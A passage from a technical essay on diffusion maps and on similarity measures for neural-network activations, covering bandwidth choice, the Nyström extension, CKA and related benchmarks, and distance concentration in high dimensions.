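There are several rules of thumb for choosing the kernel width. Dsilva, Talmon and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Representation of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems Through Manifold Learning*, often use the median distance between pairs of points, and *Emergent Spaces for Coupled Oscillators* (2020) starts from the same value and adjusts it. García-Heredia and colleagues use a low quantile of the distances. For a Swiss roll they chose the 0.5% quantile, the largest value that still unrolled the sheet. They could check this by eye because the data were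 three-dimensional. They couldn't do this for the digits and speech sounds, so they used the smallest value from the artificial data sets. They know of no objective rule that works in general.

A third approach gives each point its own bandwidth, such as the distance to its nth nearest neighbour. According to Gökdemir and Rydzewski, this improves the coordinates found in molecular simulations.

In theory, the bandwidth ε can't be too small, for two reasons. First, having only m points on a d-dimensional shape causes an error, which Coifman and Lafon give as roughly 1/(√m · ε^(d/4 + 1/2)). To halve ε without increasing this error, we need 4 times as many points on a two-dimensional surface and 2,048 times as many on a 20-dimensional one. Second, √ε must stay larger than the noise in the data, which is hard in high dimensions.

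The bandwidth also affects how many coordinates seem necessary. *Spectral Connectivity Analysis* (2008) notes that the bandwidth and the number of coordinates often interact in a complicated way, so tuning one while holding the other fixed can give misleading results. A sensible precaution is to repeat the calculation over a range of bandwidths and trust only the patterns that persist.

### Placing new points

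An eigenvector has one entry for each point in the original data, so it gives no coordinate for a new point. Recomputing the diffusion map for every new point is slow and memory-intensive, because computing time grows as n³ and memory as n² for n points. With 50,000 images, the kernel matrix alone has 2.5 billion entries.

The Nyström extension avoids this by using the property that defines an eigenvector. Averaging ψ over a point's neighbours gives λψ at that point, so dividing the average by λ gives ψ:

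ψ(new) = (1/λ) Σₖ p(new, k) ψ(k).

Here p(new, k) is the similarity of the new point to point k, divided by the sum of its similarities to all the original points. Suppose a fifth point has similarity 0.7 to points 1 and 2, and 0.1 to points 3 and 4. Its step probabilities are 0.4375 to each of the first two points and 0.0625 to each of the others. The average of the slow pattern, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.75. Dividing by 0.895 gives a slow coordinate of 0.84, so the new point belongs mostly with the first pair.

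The formula has two weaknesses. Dividing by a small eigenvalue magnifies errors, by a factor of 9.5 for the fast patterns here, so the formula is reliable only for the slow coordinates. It also gives an ordinary coordinate to a point unlike any in the data. For example, a point with similarity 0.0001 to the first pair and zero to the second gets a slow coordinate of 1.12, because dividing by the sum of the similarities removes their overall scale. We should check that sum before trusting a coordinate.

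For a large data set, one can compute the eigenvectors on a subset and extend them to the rest. *Landmark Diffusion Maps (L-dMaps)* speeds up the extension by comparing new points with a small set of representative points. The extension was up to 50 times faster on two molecular systems, with errors below 4%.

García-Heredia and colleagues replace the formula with a neural network f that takes a point and outputs its coordinates. They train it so that, for every pair of training points i and j, √(π(i) π(j)) f(i)·f(j) is as close as possible to the corresponding entry of a target matrix computed from the random walk. They prove that the optimal f is the diffusion map, up to a rotation or reflection. Training doesn't require computing eigenvectors, and the trained network can compute a new point's coordinates without using the training points.

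The learned map was less accurate than Nyström in every test on new points, though sometimes only slightly. On handwritten digits with two coordinates, its average relative error in the distances was about 17%, compared with 3% for Nyström. On a looped curve, both errors were around 2%. Most of the error came from the smallest distances, so the overall layouts looked alike.

The rotation matters more to anyone who wants to interpret the coordinates. The first coordinate of an ordinary diffusion map is the slowest pattern, but each output of the learned map may mix several patterns, so its first coordinate has no particular meaning. The rotation does not change distances.

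### Repeated harmonics

People often assume that if a diffusion map has five coordinates with large eigenvalues, the data vary in five independent ways. This is wrong even for perfect data. Dsilva and colleagues show why with a flat rectangular strip of length L₁ and width L₂, whose patterns are

cos(k₁πx/L₁) · cos(k₂πy/L₂), for k₁, k₂ = 0, 1, 2, …

Each pattern fades at a rate proportional to (k₁/L₁)² + (k₂/L₂)². On a strip 10 long and 3 wide, the first three patterns along the length have relative rates of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09. The first pattern across the width has a relative rate of 0.11, so it comes fourth. The first three coordinates are therefore cos(πx/10), cos(2πx/10) and cos(3πx/10), which all describe position along the strip.

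Keeping only the first two coordinates therefore loses the width. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second coordinate against the first gives a parabola. The plot shows a single variable twice, although it looks like a meaningful two-dimensional arrangement. This happens whenever a strip is more than twice as long as it is wide, no matter how much data is collected.

García-Heredia and colleagues kept two coordinates for their Swiss roll, and the sheet came out as a curve. They explain that the differences in connectivity across the sheet were negligible compared with those along it. Unrolled, the sheet is about 89 long and 21 wide, so by the strip formula the width should not appear until the fifth coordinate.

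Closed loops cause a different mismatch, because one angle needs two coordinates, a sine and a cosine. Two angles specify any position on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. When Dsilva and colleagues used a torus whose large radius was ten times its small one, the two coordinates for the second angle were the 15th and 16th diffusion map coordinates.

Their remedy is to test whether each new coordinate is a function of the earlier ones. They predict each point's value of ψₖ from its values of ψ₁ to ψₖ₋₁, using a linear fit to the other points nearby in those earlier coordinates. The residual rₖ is the size of the prediction errors relative to the size of ψₖ, and it is near 0 for a harmonic and near 1 for a new direction. On two Swiss rolls, one twice as tall as the other, the test picked out coordinates 1 and 2 for the taller roll and 1 and 5 for the shorter. Each pair matched the position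 along the spiral and the height. *Enabling Probabilistic Learning on Manifolds through Double Diffusion Maps* (2025) uses the same test.

A low residual is good evidence that a coordinate is redundant, but a high residual is weaker evidence that it is useful, because the earlier coordinates can't predict random noise either. In the four-point example, ψ₁ has the same value on points 1 and 2, so no function of ψ₁ can reproduce the contrast between them. That contrast is therefore a new direction, even though it is the fine detail we wanted to discard.

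Candanedo and Patiño (2026) argue in *Diffusion Maps is not Dimensionality Reduction* that diffusion coordinates are building blocks, like the sine waves that add up to a sound, and that obtaining them is not evidence that the data have few dimensions. Any set of distinct points has a full set of eigenvectors, and the number with appreciable eigenvalues depends on the bandwidth ε. For a d-dimensional shape, that number grows roughly as ε^(−d/2) as ε shrinks, so halving ε roughly doubles it for a surface (d = 2).

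To test this, Candanedo and Patiño rolled up a sheet 60 long and 10 wide and compared diffusion maps with Isomap and UMAP (another popular method for reducing data to a few dimensions). They gave each method between 1 and 1,024 coordinates, then fitted weighted sums of those coordinates to the true positions on the sheet. Isomap did well with very few coordinates. The diffusion map did badly with so few, but with enough coordinates it became the most accurate of the three.

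The test puts diffusion maps at some disadvantage because it allows only weighted sums. The first coordinate is a cosine that steadily rises or falls along the sheet, so each value matches one position along the length. But the cosine flattens near the ends, so it isn't proportional to that position. A nonlinear fit could recover the length from this coordinate and the width from roughly the sixth. Someone would still have to pick out the sixth, and Candanedo and Patiño are right that the eigenvalues alone aren't enough to do that. Real activations have no true sheet to compare against, so the choice needs another criterion, such as how well the coordinates predict what the network does.

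### Recovering a known variable

Diffusion maps have recovered coarse-grained variables in systems where those variables were already known, but the results depended heavily on the similarity measure. Dsilva and colleagues simulated 1,000 cells that move along a line and reverse direction at random. Two variables describe the whole population: the fraction of cells that set off to the right, and the time since the start. They summarised each state as a histogram of the cells' positions and compared histograms by earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one histogram would have to be moved, and how far, to turn it into the other. The resulting coordinates had correlations above 80% with the known variables. With straight-line distance between the same histograms, the correlations were all below 60%, and below 20% for one of the two sets of simulations. When two groups of cells don't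 overlap, straight-line distance doesn't reflect how far apart they are.

*Emergent Spaces for Coupled Oscillators* also used histograms, in a simulation of 8,000 oscillators that gradually synchronise. Relabelling the oscillators doesn't change the histogram of their phases. The diffusion map recovered a variable that corresponds one-to-one with the standard measure of synchrony.

Laing, Frewen and Kevrekidis study the case closest to a neural network in *Coarse-grained dynamics of an activity bump in a neural field model*. A neural field is a model of brain tissue that describes activity as a function of position. Here the positions form a ring, and a single bump of activity travels around it, occasionally reversing direction because of noise. The model's state is a list of 200 numbers, the activity and fatigue at each of 100 positions.

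Laing and colleagues already had a good coarse-grained variable, the gap V between the peaks of activity and fatigue. Fatigue lags behind activity, so V shows which way the bump is moving and how fast. To test whether a diffusion map could find this variable without being given V, they ran a long simulation and sampled it 3,750 times. They first rescaled each sample and rotated it so that all the bumps lined up. The samples then fell on a one-dimensional curve in the diffusion coordinates, with bumps moving right at one end, bumps moving left at the other and reversals in between. The first non-constant coordinate was almost one-to-one with V.

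They also checked whether this coordinate could predict the model's behaviour. They searched for full 200-number states where the coordinate was −0.5, using the Nyström formula to compute it for each candidate, and ran many short simulations from those states. On average the coordinate drifted at −0.00339 per unit of time, and its random spreading had a strength of 0.00320, compared with −0.00351 and 0.00330 in the long simulation. This agreement within about 4% suggests that the coordinate's present value largely determines how it will change next, as the closure test requires, but they report the comparison for only one value.

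Lining up the bumps relied on substantial prior knowledge. It removed the bump's position on the ring, which would otherwise have been a second variable to find. Even then, the plot of the coordinate against V was a slightly thick line, and Laing and colleagues suggest that one variable may not be quite enough.

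## Similarity between activation vectors and what each measure ignores

Dsilva and colleagues recovered the variables underlying their moving cells with one distance but not with another, using the same data and algorithm. We also have to choose a distance between activation vectors, and for some distances we can work out in advance which variables a diffusion map will miss.

If a measure puts two inputs at distance zero from each other, and every other input is equally far from both, their rows in the Markov matrix are identical. By the Nyström formula, they then get the same value on every coordinate with a nonzero eigenvalue, whatever the bandwidth or number of steps. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) calls a distance that can be zero between different objects a "pseudodistance", and notes that treating all objects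 at distance zero as one turns it into a true distance. A measure that puts different inputs at distance zero therefore groups them before the random walk begins.

### Four ways to compare two vectors

The Euclidean distance between two activation vectors is zero only if they are identical, so it never treats different vectors as the same. It stays the same if we add one fixed vector to all the activation vectors, or if we rotate or reflect them all together, which includes reordering the units. Rescaling a single unit changes it, and units whose activations vary widely contribute most of the distance.

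Cosine similarity compares directions:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (|x| |y|),

where x·y is the sum of the products of matching entries and |x| is the length of x. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the three-unit toy network it is 0.87 for A and B, 0.41 for B and C, and 0 for A and C. Multiplying a vector by a positive number changes only its length, so cosine similarity treats (2, 1, 1) and (20, 10, 10) as identical. If a layer encodes how strongly a concept applies purely by the length of the vector, a diffusion map built on cosine similarity can't find that variable.

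Correlation subtracts each vector's average from its entries and then takes the cosine, so it also ignores any variable that raises or lowers every unit by the same amount. In the toy network, A and C have a cosine of 0 but a correlation of −1, because C is above its average exactly where A is below its own.

Whitened distance, or Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how widely the data spread in each direction:

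d² = (x − y)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − y),

where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. We get the same result by finding the principal components, dividing each by its standard deviation and measuring Euclidean distance. Every direction then has equal variance, so no invertible linear transformation of the layer has any effect, but a direction of pure noise counts as much as any other. Whitening also needs a lot of data. It puts the toy's three inputs at exactly equal distances from one another, and the same would normally happen with 1,000 inputs to a layer of 4,096 units, which makes the distances useless. One needs far more inputs than units, or has to keep only the leading components.

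| Measure | Changes that leave it unaltered | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | shifting, rotating or reflecting all vectors together | nothing in principle, but large differences swamp small ones |
| Cosine similarity | rotating all vectors together; lengthening or shortening any one of them | a variable carried only by a vector's length |
| Correlation | reordering the units; lengthening or shortening any vector; adding the same number to all its entries | a variable carried only by length or by average activity |
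| Whitened distance | any shift or invertible linear transformation of all vectors together | which directions vary most, including a direction's growth during training |

The scale of a hidden unit is often arbitrary. In a network whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing any output. Of the four measures, only whitened distance is unaffected by this rescaling. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus described a similar problem in 2024 for recommender systems that make predictions from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Doubling one coordinate of every user vector and halving the same coordinate of every item vector preserves all the predictions but changes the cosine similarities between items.

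Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts this result but blames the training rather than the measure. If training keeps every vector at length 1, this rescaling is no longer available, and Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours identically because

d² = 2(1 − cos).

That is a good defence for models trained this way, such as the image–text model CLIP, but it doesn't extend to ordinary hidden layers. Bouhsine lists deep networks among the cases where the problem is real. Dividing each vector by its length after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scales have already changed the vector's direction.

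### A large difference that the output ignores

In a hypothetical layer with two units, the first has activation 10 for bright photographs and −10 for dark ones, and the second has activation 1 for photographs of cats and −1 for all others. The next layer multiplies the first unit's activation by zero and passes on the second's as the network's output. The activation vectors are (10, 1) for a bright photograph of a cat, (10, −1) for a bright photograph of something else, (−10, 1) for a dark photograph of a cat and (−10, −1) for a dark photograph of something else.

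The random walk on these four points has a pattern that contrasts bright with dark, a pattern that contrasts cats with non-cats, and a pattern that multiplies those two together. Their eigenvalues depend on where the distances come from:

| Distances taken from | Kernel | Brightness | Cat | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the activations | exp(−d²/100) | 0.964 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| the activations, rescaled to unit variance | exp(−d²/4) | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.214 |
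| the output | exp(−d²/4) | 0 | 0.462 | 0 |

In the first row, changing the brightness moves a point by 20, so the similarity is k = exp(−400/100) = 0.018 and the eigenvalue of the brightness pattern is (1 − k)/(1 + k), or 0.964. Changing the cat unit moves a point by only 2, so k is 0.961 and the eigenvalue is 0.020. A diffusion map would keep the brightness pattern and lose the cat pattern within a step or two. Tuning the bandwidth can't reverse the order, because k is smaller for brightness at every bandwidth. PCA fails in the same way, since brightness accounts for 99% of the variance.

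The units are uncorrelated here, so rescaling them is the same as whitening. It makes the cat pattern as prominent as brightness, but not more so. When two patterns have equal eigenvalues, any mixture of them is also an eigenvector, so software might return a coordinate that contrasts bright cats with dark non-cats. In a layer of 1,000 units, whitening would make the cat pattern one of 1,000 equally prominent patterns.

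Only the distances between outputs isolate the variable that determines the output. A bright cat and a dark cat produce the same output, so the distance between them is zero and no coordinate computed from these distances can separate them.

Brightness also produces the larger cosine distances in this example. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) is 1.98 between photographs that differ only in brightness and 0.02 between those that differ only in the cat unit. Now suppose the brightness unit's activation is 100 higher for every photograph. This constant carries no information about any photograph, the next layer still ignores the unit, and the Euclidean distances don't change. But all the cosines rise above 0.999, and the cat unit now produces cosine distances roughly a hundred times as large as brightness does, so the order reverses.

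Shifts of this kind may matter in real networks. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) averages the cosine over 1,000 random pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) in each layer of a language model, and interprets a high average as a sign that the vectors have collapsed into a narrow cone. Vectors in a narrow cone share a large common component, so subtracting the average vector before computing cosines can change which inputs count as neighbours.

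Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, may have found a real version of the brightness unit. They fed 2,048 web texts to 24 language models and found each text's ten nearest neighbours by cosine distance. For a text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten neighbours, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. The neighbours included a report of criminal charges and a quiz about a baking programme. Many ended with an invitation to follow somebody on Twitter, and Wolfram and Schein suggest that this may dominate the activations at those layers. They took the activations at the last token, which would make a text's ending especially prominent.

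At layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the same text had ten entirely new neighbours, six of which were also its neighbours at layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B. This time Wolfram and Schein found no superficial feature to explain the match. The neighbours aren't accidental, since separately trained models share most of them. But this overlap doesn't show whether the models use whatever the neighbours have in common.

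Whitening works much better when something other than the spread of the data determines how to rescale each direction. Evans, Cameron and Tiwary (2022) did this for simulated molecules in *Computing committors in collective variables via Mahalanobis diffusion maps*. Chemists often describe a molecule by a few angles or distances, and thermal noise moves these quantities further in some directions than in others. An ordinary Gaussian kernel assumes equal noise in all directions. Evans and colleagues measured each displacement relative to the local strength of the noise, and proved that with α = ½ the resulting walk approximates the dynamics of those quantities.

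One test of this walk was to compute the probability that a molecule reaches one stable state before another. For alanine dipeptide, a small molecule often used as a test case, the whitened version agreed well with an independent numerical solution, while the ordinary version was notably less accurate. For a cluster of seven particles, the ordinary version put the boundary where the two states are equally likely to be reached first in entirely the wrong place. We have no equivalent rule for photographs in a classifier, because there is no such motion to measure.

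### When short distances are enough

Isomap and diffusion maps both build long distances from short steps, so a similarity measure may only need to be accurate for near neighbours. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) use this idea in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* to argue that cosine similarity can encode the geometry of a concept such as colour or time.

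They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them. For dates, the values are the days of the year and the distance is the number of days between them, going whichever way round the year is shorter. They assume that an activation vector is a sum of parts, one for each feature present in the input, and that each part has a strength and a direction. Their argument about the directions needs two hypotheses:

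1. Each value of the feature corresponds to exactly one direction, and the direction changes continuously with the value.
2. For nearby values, the cosine similarity between directions is a smooth function g of the squared distance between the values, and it falls as the distance grows from zero.

The main theorem then follows quite easily. Directions have length 1, so the squared Euclidean distance between two of them is 2(1 − cos). For two values a small distance d apart, the cosine is about 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is negative. The two directions are therefore about √(−2g′(0)) · d apart. Adding up many small steps gives

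length of path among directions = √(−2g′(0)) × length of path among values.

The factor is the same everywhere, so the shortest path between two directions corresponds to the shortest path between the two values. We don't need to know g, and the cosine between distant values can be anything.

Modell and colleagues tested this on colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns each text into 3,072 numbers, and on the years 1900 to 1999 in layer 7 of the language model GPT-2 small. They measured path lengths through a graph of nearest neighbours, as Isomap does. They warn that shortcuts in the graph can badly distort these lengths. The years lay on a curve in almost perfect order (rank correlation above 0.99), but recent years were too far apart.

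They then replaced the year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 came out. On this scale the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The correlation between the two sets of path lengths was now 0.99. For dates, the correlation was 0.97 with the original circular distance, although the cosine didn't match that distance for dates far apart. They describe the evidence for colours as weak.

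The 0.99 result for years is less impressive than it looks, because any smooth curve matches a straight line perfectly if we may stretch the line freely, and the logarithm was chosen after the simple scale had failed. It still counts in the result's favour that such a simple formula works. A feature with two or more dimensions would be a stricter test of the hypotheses, because it allows less freedom in stretching.

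For the years, a sparse autoencoder first had to isolate the relevant part of each activation vector. For the text embeddings, the distances fitted only after projecting them onto the first few principal components, and Modell and colleagues doubt that the discarded components were mostly noise, because those components often had clear structure. So the theorem applies to a feature already separated from the rest, whereas a diffusion map on raw activations uses cosines that mix all the features.

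Each of these tests also required guessing the right distance between values. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) avoids guessing by correlating path lengths among activations with path lengths among the network's output probabilities. It excludes pairs of points on the same path because including them would raise the correlation by construction.

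### Comparing whole snapshots

To compare two checkpoints or two networks, we need a measure of similarity between snapshots rather than between single vectors. We usually compute a matrix of similarities between inputs for each snapshot, then compare the two matrices. The snapshots must come from the same inputs, but they can have different numbers of units.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does this in three steps. First, choose a kernel and compute the similarity S(i, j) of every pair of inputs. The linear version uses x·y and the other common version uses the Gaussian kernel. Second, centre each matrix by subtracting its row and column averages and adding back its overall average. Third, multiply the centred matrices S̃₁ and S̃₂ entry by entry, add up the products and divide by the sizes of the matrices:

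CKA = Σ S̃₁(i, j) S̃₂(i, j) / √(Σ S̃₁(i, j)² · Σ S̃₂(i, j)²).

Distance correlation uses the same formula with a matrix of Euclidean distances in place of similarities. Linear CKA and distance correlation both ignore shifts, rotations and changes in a snapshot's overall scale. They still depend on the scale of individual directions, so they have the same weakness as Euclidean distance.

The cat network shows how serious this can be. If its layer loses the cat unit, the network can no longer produce the right output, but the damaged layer still has a linear CKA of 0.99995 and a distance correlation of 0.997 with the original. A copy of the layer that keeps only the cat unit still works perfectly, yet its linear CKA with the original is 0.01 and its distance correlation is 0.05.

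Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is the counterpart of whitened distance. It looks for weighted sums of units in one snapshot that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums in the other, so it ignores any invertible linear transformation. It gives both copies a perfect score of 1 because each shares a unit with the original. This score describes the working copy more accurately, but it doesn't show that the other copy is broken.

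### CKA as a random walk

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, connect these measures to diffusion maps. They show that CKA, distance correlation and similar measures depend only on a Markov matrix that we can construct from the similarities. For N inputs, start with a walk that moves to every input with probability 1/N. Then add the centred similarity matrix, multiplied by the largest number that leaves no entry negative:

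P = (uniform walk) + a · S̃.

Each row of S̃ sums to zero, so each row of P still sums to 1. Centring P removes the uniform part, and the division in the CKA formula cancels a, so CKA is the same whether computed from P or S. In the cat network with the linear kernel, a walker at (10, 1) stays there with probability 0.5, moves to (10, −1) with probability 0.495 and to (−10, 1) with probability 0.005, and never moves to (−10, −1).

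This random walk differs somewhat from that of a diffusion map. No entry of P can exceed 2/N, so with 10,000 inputs a walker stays where it is with probability at most 0.0002, twice what a uniform random choice would give. Khandait and Gerken acknowledge that a single step is close to uniform, whereas a step of a small-bandwidth Gaussian walk stays within a neighbourhood.

They build two new kinds of measure from P. The multi-scale version compares powers of P, which correspond to walks of several steps. The product of the uniform part and the centred part is zero, so taking the t-th power of P raises each eigenvalue of aS̃ to the power t. In the cat network, the eigenvalues are 0.990 for brightness and 0.0099 for the cat pattern after one step, and 0.980 and 0.0001 after two. With a linear kernel, longer walks therefore increase the relative weight of the directions that already dominate.

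The other version fuses several layers by multiplying their Markov matrices, a technique called alternating diffusion. The walker takes a step using the similarities in one layer, then a step using those in the next. Two inputs are strongly linked only if some third input is close to the first in one layer and to the second in the next. This could help filter out variables that a network discards. If we fuse the cat network's layer with a later one that keeps only the cat unit, brightness disappears from the product and the cat pattern remains.

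The theory behind alternating diffusion assumes that every layer depends on a common variable, with disturbances that are independent between layers. Khandait and Gerken acknowledge that this is an idealisation, because each layer is a function of the one before. They also fuse at most eight layers, because the product of many layers' diffusion matrices approaches a uniform random walk, which carries no information.

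### How well the measures track real differences

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, built a benchmark to find out which of these measures detect differences that matter. It covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven data sets of graphs, text and images. There are six tests:

- In two of them, a good measure should give lower similarity to networks that differ more in accuracy or in their individual outputs. The networks differ only in the random seed of their training.
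- Three ask whether a measure can separate groups of networks that learned from different material: true or randomised labels, inputs with or without a shortcut that gives away the answer, and differently altered copies of the data.
- The last asks whether layers further apart in a network have lower similarity.

The two tests based on predictions are the most relevant to choosing a coarse-grained variable. They use rank correlations, where 1 would mean that the measure orders all the pairs of networks correctly and 0 that it is no help. These are the results for a graph network, a language model and an image classifier:

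| Measure | Accuracy: GraphSAGE | Accuracy: BERT | Accuracy: ResNet-18 | Outputs: GraphSAGE | Outputs: BERT | Outputs: ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Distance correlation | 0.42 | −0.10 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |
| Best of the 24 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
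| Worst of the 24 | −0.29 | −0.38 | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.32 | −0.41 |

Even the best results are moderate, and the best measure usually differs from column to column. A negative value means that networks with more similar activations tended to differ more in what they did. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Many measures did much better at separating networks by how they were trained, with perfect scores on some image tests, but those differences in training were large and deliberate.

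The benchmark also directly tests the effect of ignoring overall scale. It includes two versions of Procrustes alignment, which rotates one snapshot to fit the other as closely as possible. They differ only in whether they first rescale each snapshot to the same size. Rescaling lowered the score for telling apart BERT models trained on true and randomised labels from 0.86 to 0.49, but it raised the correlation with output differences in GraphSAGE from −0.18 to 0.63. Overall scale was therefore informative in the first case and unhelpful in the second, and we could not have determined this from the activations alone.

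Khandait and Gerken ran their measures on the same benchmark. Fusing layers produced some of the highest correlations so far, and also some clear failures:

| Network and data | Test | CKA | CKA with fused layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | accuracy | −0.06 | 0.43 |
| SmolLM2, film reviews | outputs | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| VGG11, images | accuracy | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| ALBERT, film reviews | accuracy | 0.66 | 0.14 |
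| BERT, sentence pairs | accuracy | 0.18 | −0.09 |
| SmolLM2, sentence pairs | outputs | 0.08 | −0.31 |
| GraphSAGE, Flickr | accuracy | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| ViT-B/32, images | accuracy | −0.26 | −0.26 |

The highest value was 0.74, for distance correlation with fused layers on SmolLM2's outputs for film reviews. The multi-scale version made little difference. It raised CKA's correlation with accuracy from 0.36 to 0.38 for ResNet-18 and lowered its correlation with outputs from 0.48 to 0.39 for BERT on film reviews.

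For the language and image models, Khandait and Gerken used different layers for different tests and architectures. For BERT, they fused five layers spread through the network to track accuracy, but only the last two to track outputs. They discuss which selection is "most effective", which suggests they compared several, and that would make the best scores somewhat optimistic. They used the same layers for film reviews and sentence pairs, and the improvement for BERT didn't carry over.

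A second benchmark gives cleaner evidence because all eight layers of every network were fused. It compares similarity with accuracy on unusual test data for 100 BERT models, made from ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. CKA with fused layers reached a rank correlation of 0.41 on sentences involving antonyms, compared with 0.23 for ordinary CKA, and 0.20 on numerical reasoning, compared with 0.12. Fusing layers seems to capture something that a single layer misses, at least in some language models, but most of the variation in accuracy remains unexplained.

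### Telling families of networks apart

Measures that ignore less can better identify what kind of network produced a set of activations. *A Data-Driven Typology of Vision Models from Integrated Representational Metrics* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 image models trained on the same photographs, grouped into families by architecture and by whether training used labels. For each measure, it computed d′, the difference between the average similarity within families and the average similarity across families, divided by the typical spread of those similarities.

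| Measure | What it allows when matching two networks | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | no fitting: compares the correlations between inputs | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | no fitting: compares the similarities between inputs | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | pairing up individual units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes alignment | rotations and reflections | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | any linear map from one network to the other | 2.09 |
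| Projection-weighted CCA | any linear map of either network | 1.55 |
| Singular vector CCA | the same, after dropping minor directions | 1.02 |

Among the measures that fit one network to another, those that allow a more flexible fit separate families less well. Wu and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of inputs and the tuning of individual units are characteristic of a family, while the information that a linear map can extract is more widely shared. They leave open whether networks converge on the same information or the flexible measures are just less sensitive.

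They also combined all the measures by similarity network fusion, which repeatedly updates each measure's graph of models using the average of the other graphs. This raised d′ to 11.84. Some of that increase probably comes from the method itself, because it strengthens links between near neighbours in every round. The clusters are still informative, since models trained without labels mostly grouped together across architectures. A ResNet trained without labels was closer to a transformer trained without labels than to a ResNet trained with them.

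A measure can have a high d′ without being the right one for finding coarse-grained variables. For example, if two families of networks treated brightness differently and cats identically, a measure dominated by brightness would separate them very well. Wu and colleagues mostly used activations from the layer just before the output. They don't know whether models in the same cluster also make the same mistakes.

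## Why nearby points can mislead in high dimensions

A random walk built from similarities finds structure only if some points are much closer together than others. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all distances can be about the same, even Euclidean distances, which in principle reflect every difference between two points.

Pure noise shows the effect most clearly. Let x and y be vectors of d independent Gaussian numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry of x − y has variance 2, so the squared distance is twice a sum of d squared standard Gaussians. That sum has mean d and variance 2d. The squared distance therefore has mean 2d and standard deviation 2√(2d), and dividing the second by the first gives

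relative spread = √(2/d).

For independent points drawn from an isotropic Gaussian in two dimensions, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two points is as large as its mean. At d = 4,096, a common layer width in language models, it is only 2.2% of the mean. Among 1,000 such points, a point's nearest neighbour is only about 3% closer than average, and its furthest only about 3% further away. Statisticians call this distance concentration.

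Suppose we set the bandwidth so that 4ε equals the typical squared distance. Every similarity between different points is then exp(−1), or 0.368, give or take 0.008. On 1,000 points the walker moves almost uniformly at random. One eigenvalue is 1, as always, and the other 999 lie between about 0.001 and 0.003, with no gap. A narrower kernel fails in the opposite way:

| 4ε as a share of the typical squared distance | Similarity of two points | Typical size of the other 999 eigenvalues |
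|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.002 |
| 1/5 | 0.0067 | 0.13 |
| 1/7 | 0.0009 | 0.52 |
| 1/10 | 0.00005 | 0.96 |
| 1/20 | 0.000000002 | 0.999998 |

In the last row every point is isolated, and a careless reader of the eigenvalues would count a thousand long-lived groups. The eigenvalues rise more or less together, so no bandwidth produces a gap between them. The lack of a gap is correct for noise, which has no structure to find, but problems arise when the data do have structure.

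Suppose the 1,000 points form two groups of 500 whose centres are 6.3 apart. The noise along the line between the centres has a standard deviation of 1, so anyone who knew that direction could sort all but about one point in a thousand into the correct group. This separation has little effect on distances in the full space. The squared distance between two points is about 8,192 if they are in the same group, and only about 40 more, or half a percent, if they are in different groups. As a result, about 30% of the points have their nearest neighbour in the wrong group.

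The full kernel matrix separates the groups much better than nearest neighbours do. By standard results on large random matrices, the eigenvector that separates the groups has an eigenvalue of about 0.0045, just above the noise level of 0.003, and the signs of its entries put more than 99% of the points in the right group. Each entry averages over a thousand weak comparisons, whereas a nearest neighbour is determined by a single extreme one. But someone looking for eigenvalues near 1 would overlook this one.

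### Effective dimension

Real activations don't vary equally in all directions. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, the squared distance between two Gaussian points has mean 2Σλ and variance 8Σλ². The relative spread is then √(2/D), where

D = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

D is the effective dimension. It equals d when every direction has the same variance, and 1 when only one direction varies. At D = 20 the spread is 32%, however many units the layer has, and a kernel can easily distinguish near points from far ones. Real activations may avoid concentration in this way.

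Directions with low variance still matter if there are enough of them. If 20 directions have variance 1, giving each of the other 4,076 a variance of 0.01 raises the effective dimension from 20 to 181 and reduces the spread to about 10%.

Distances can also mislead when the effective dimension is low. If one of 4,096 units has a standard deviation of 50 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1, the effective dimension drops to 7. The distances no longer concentrate, but only because that one unit accounts for 99.9% of the variation in squared distances.

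Units with unusually large activations also distort cosine similarity, as the brightness unit did when its activation was 100 higher for every photograph. Subtracting the average vector removes a constant shift like that one, but doesn't help when the large activation varies between inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier protocol that caps unusually large values before looking for neighbours, which limits the distortion in both cases.

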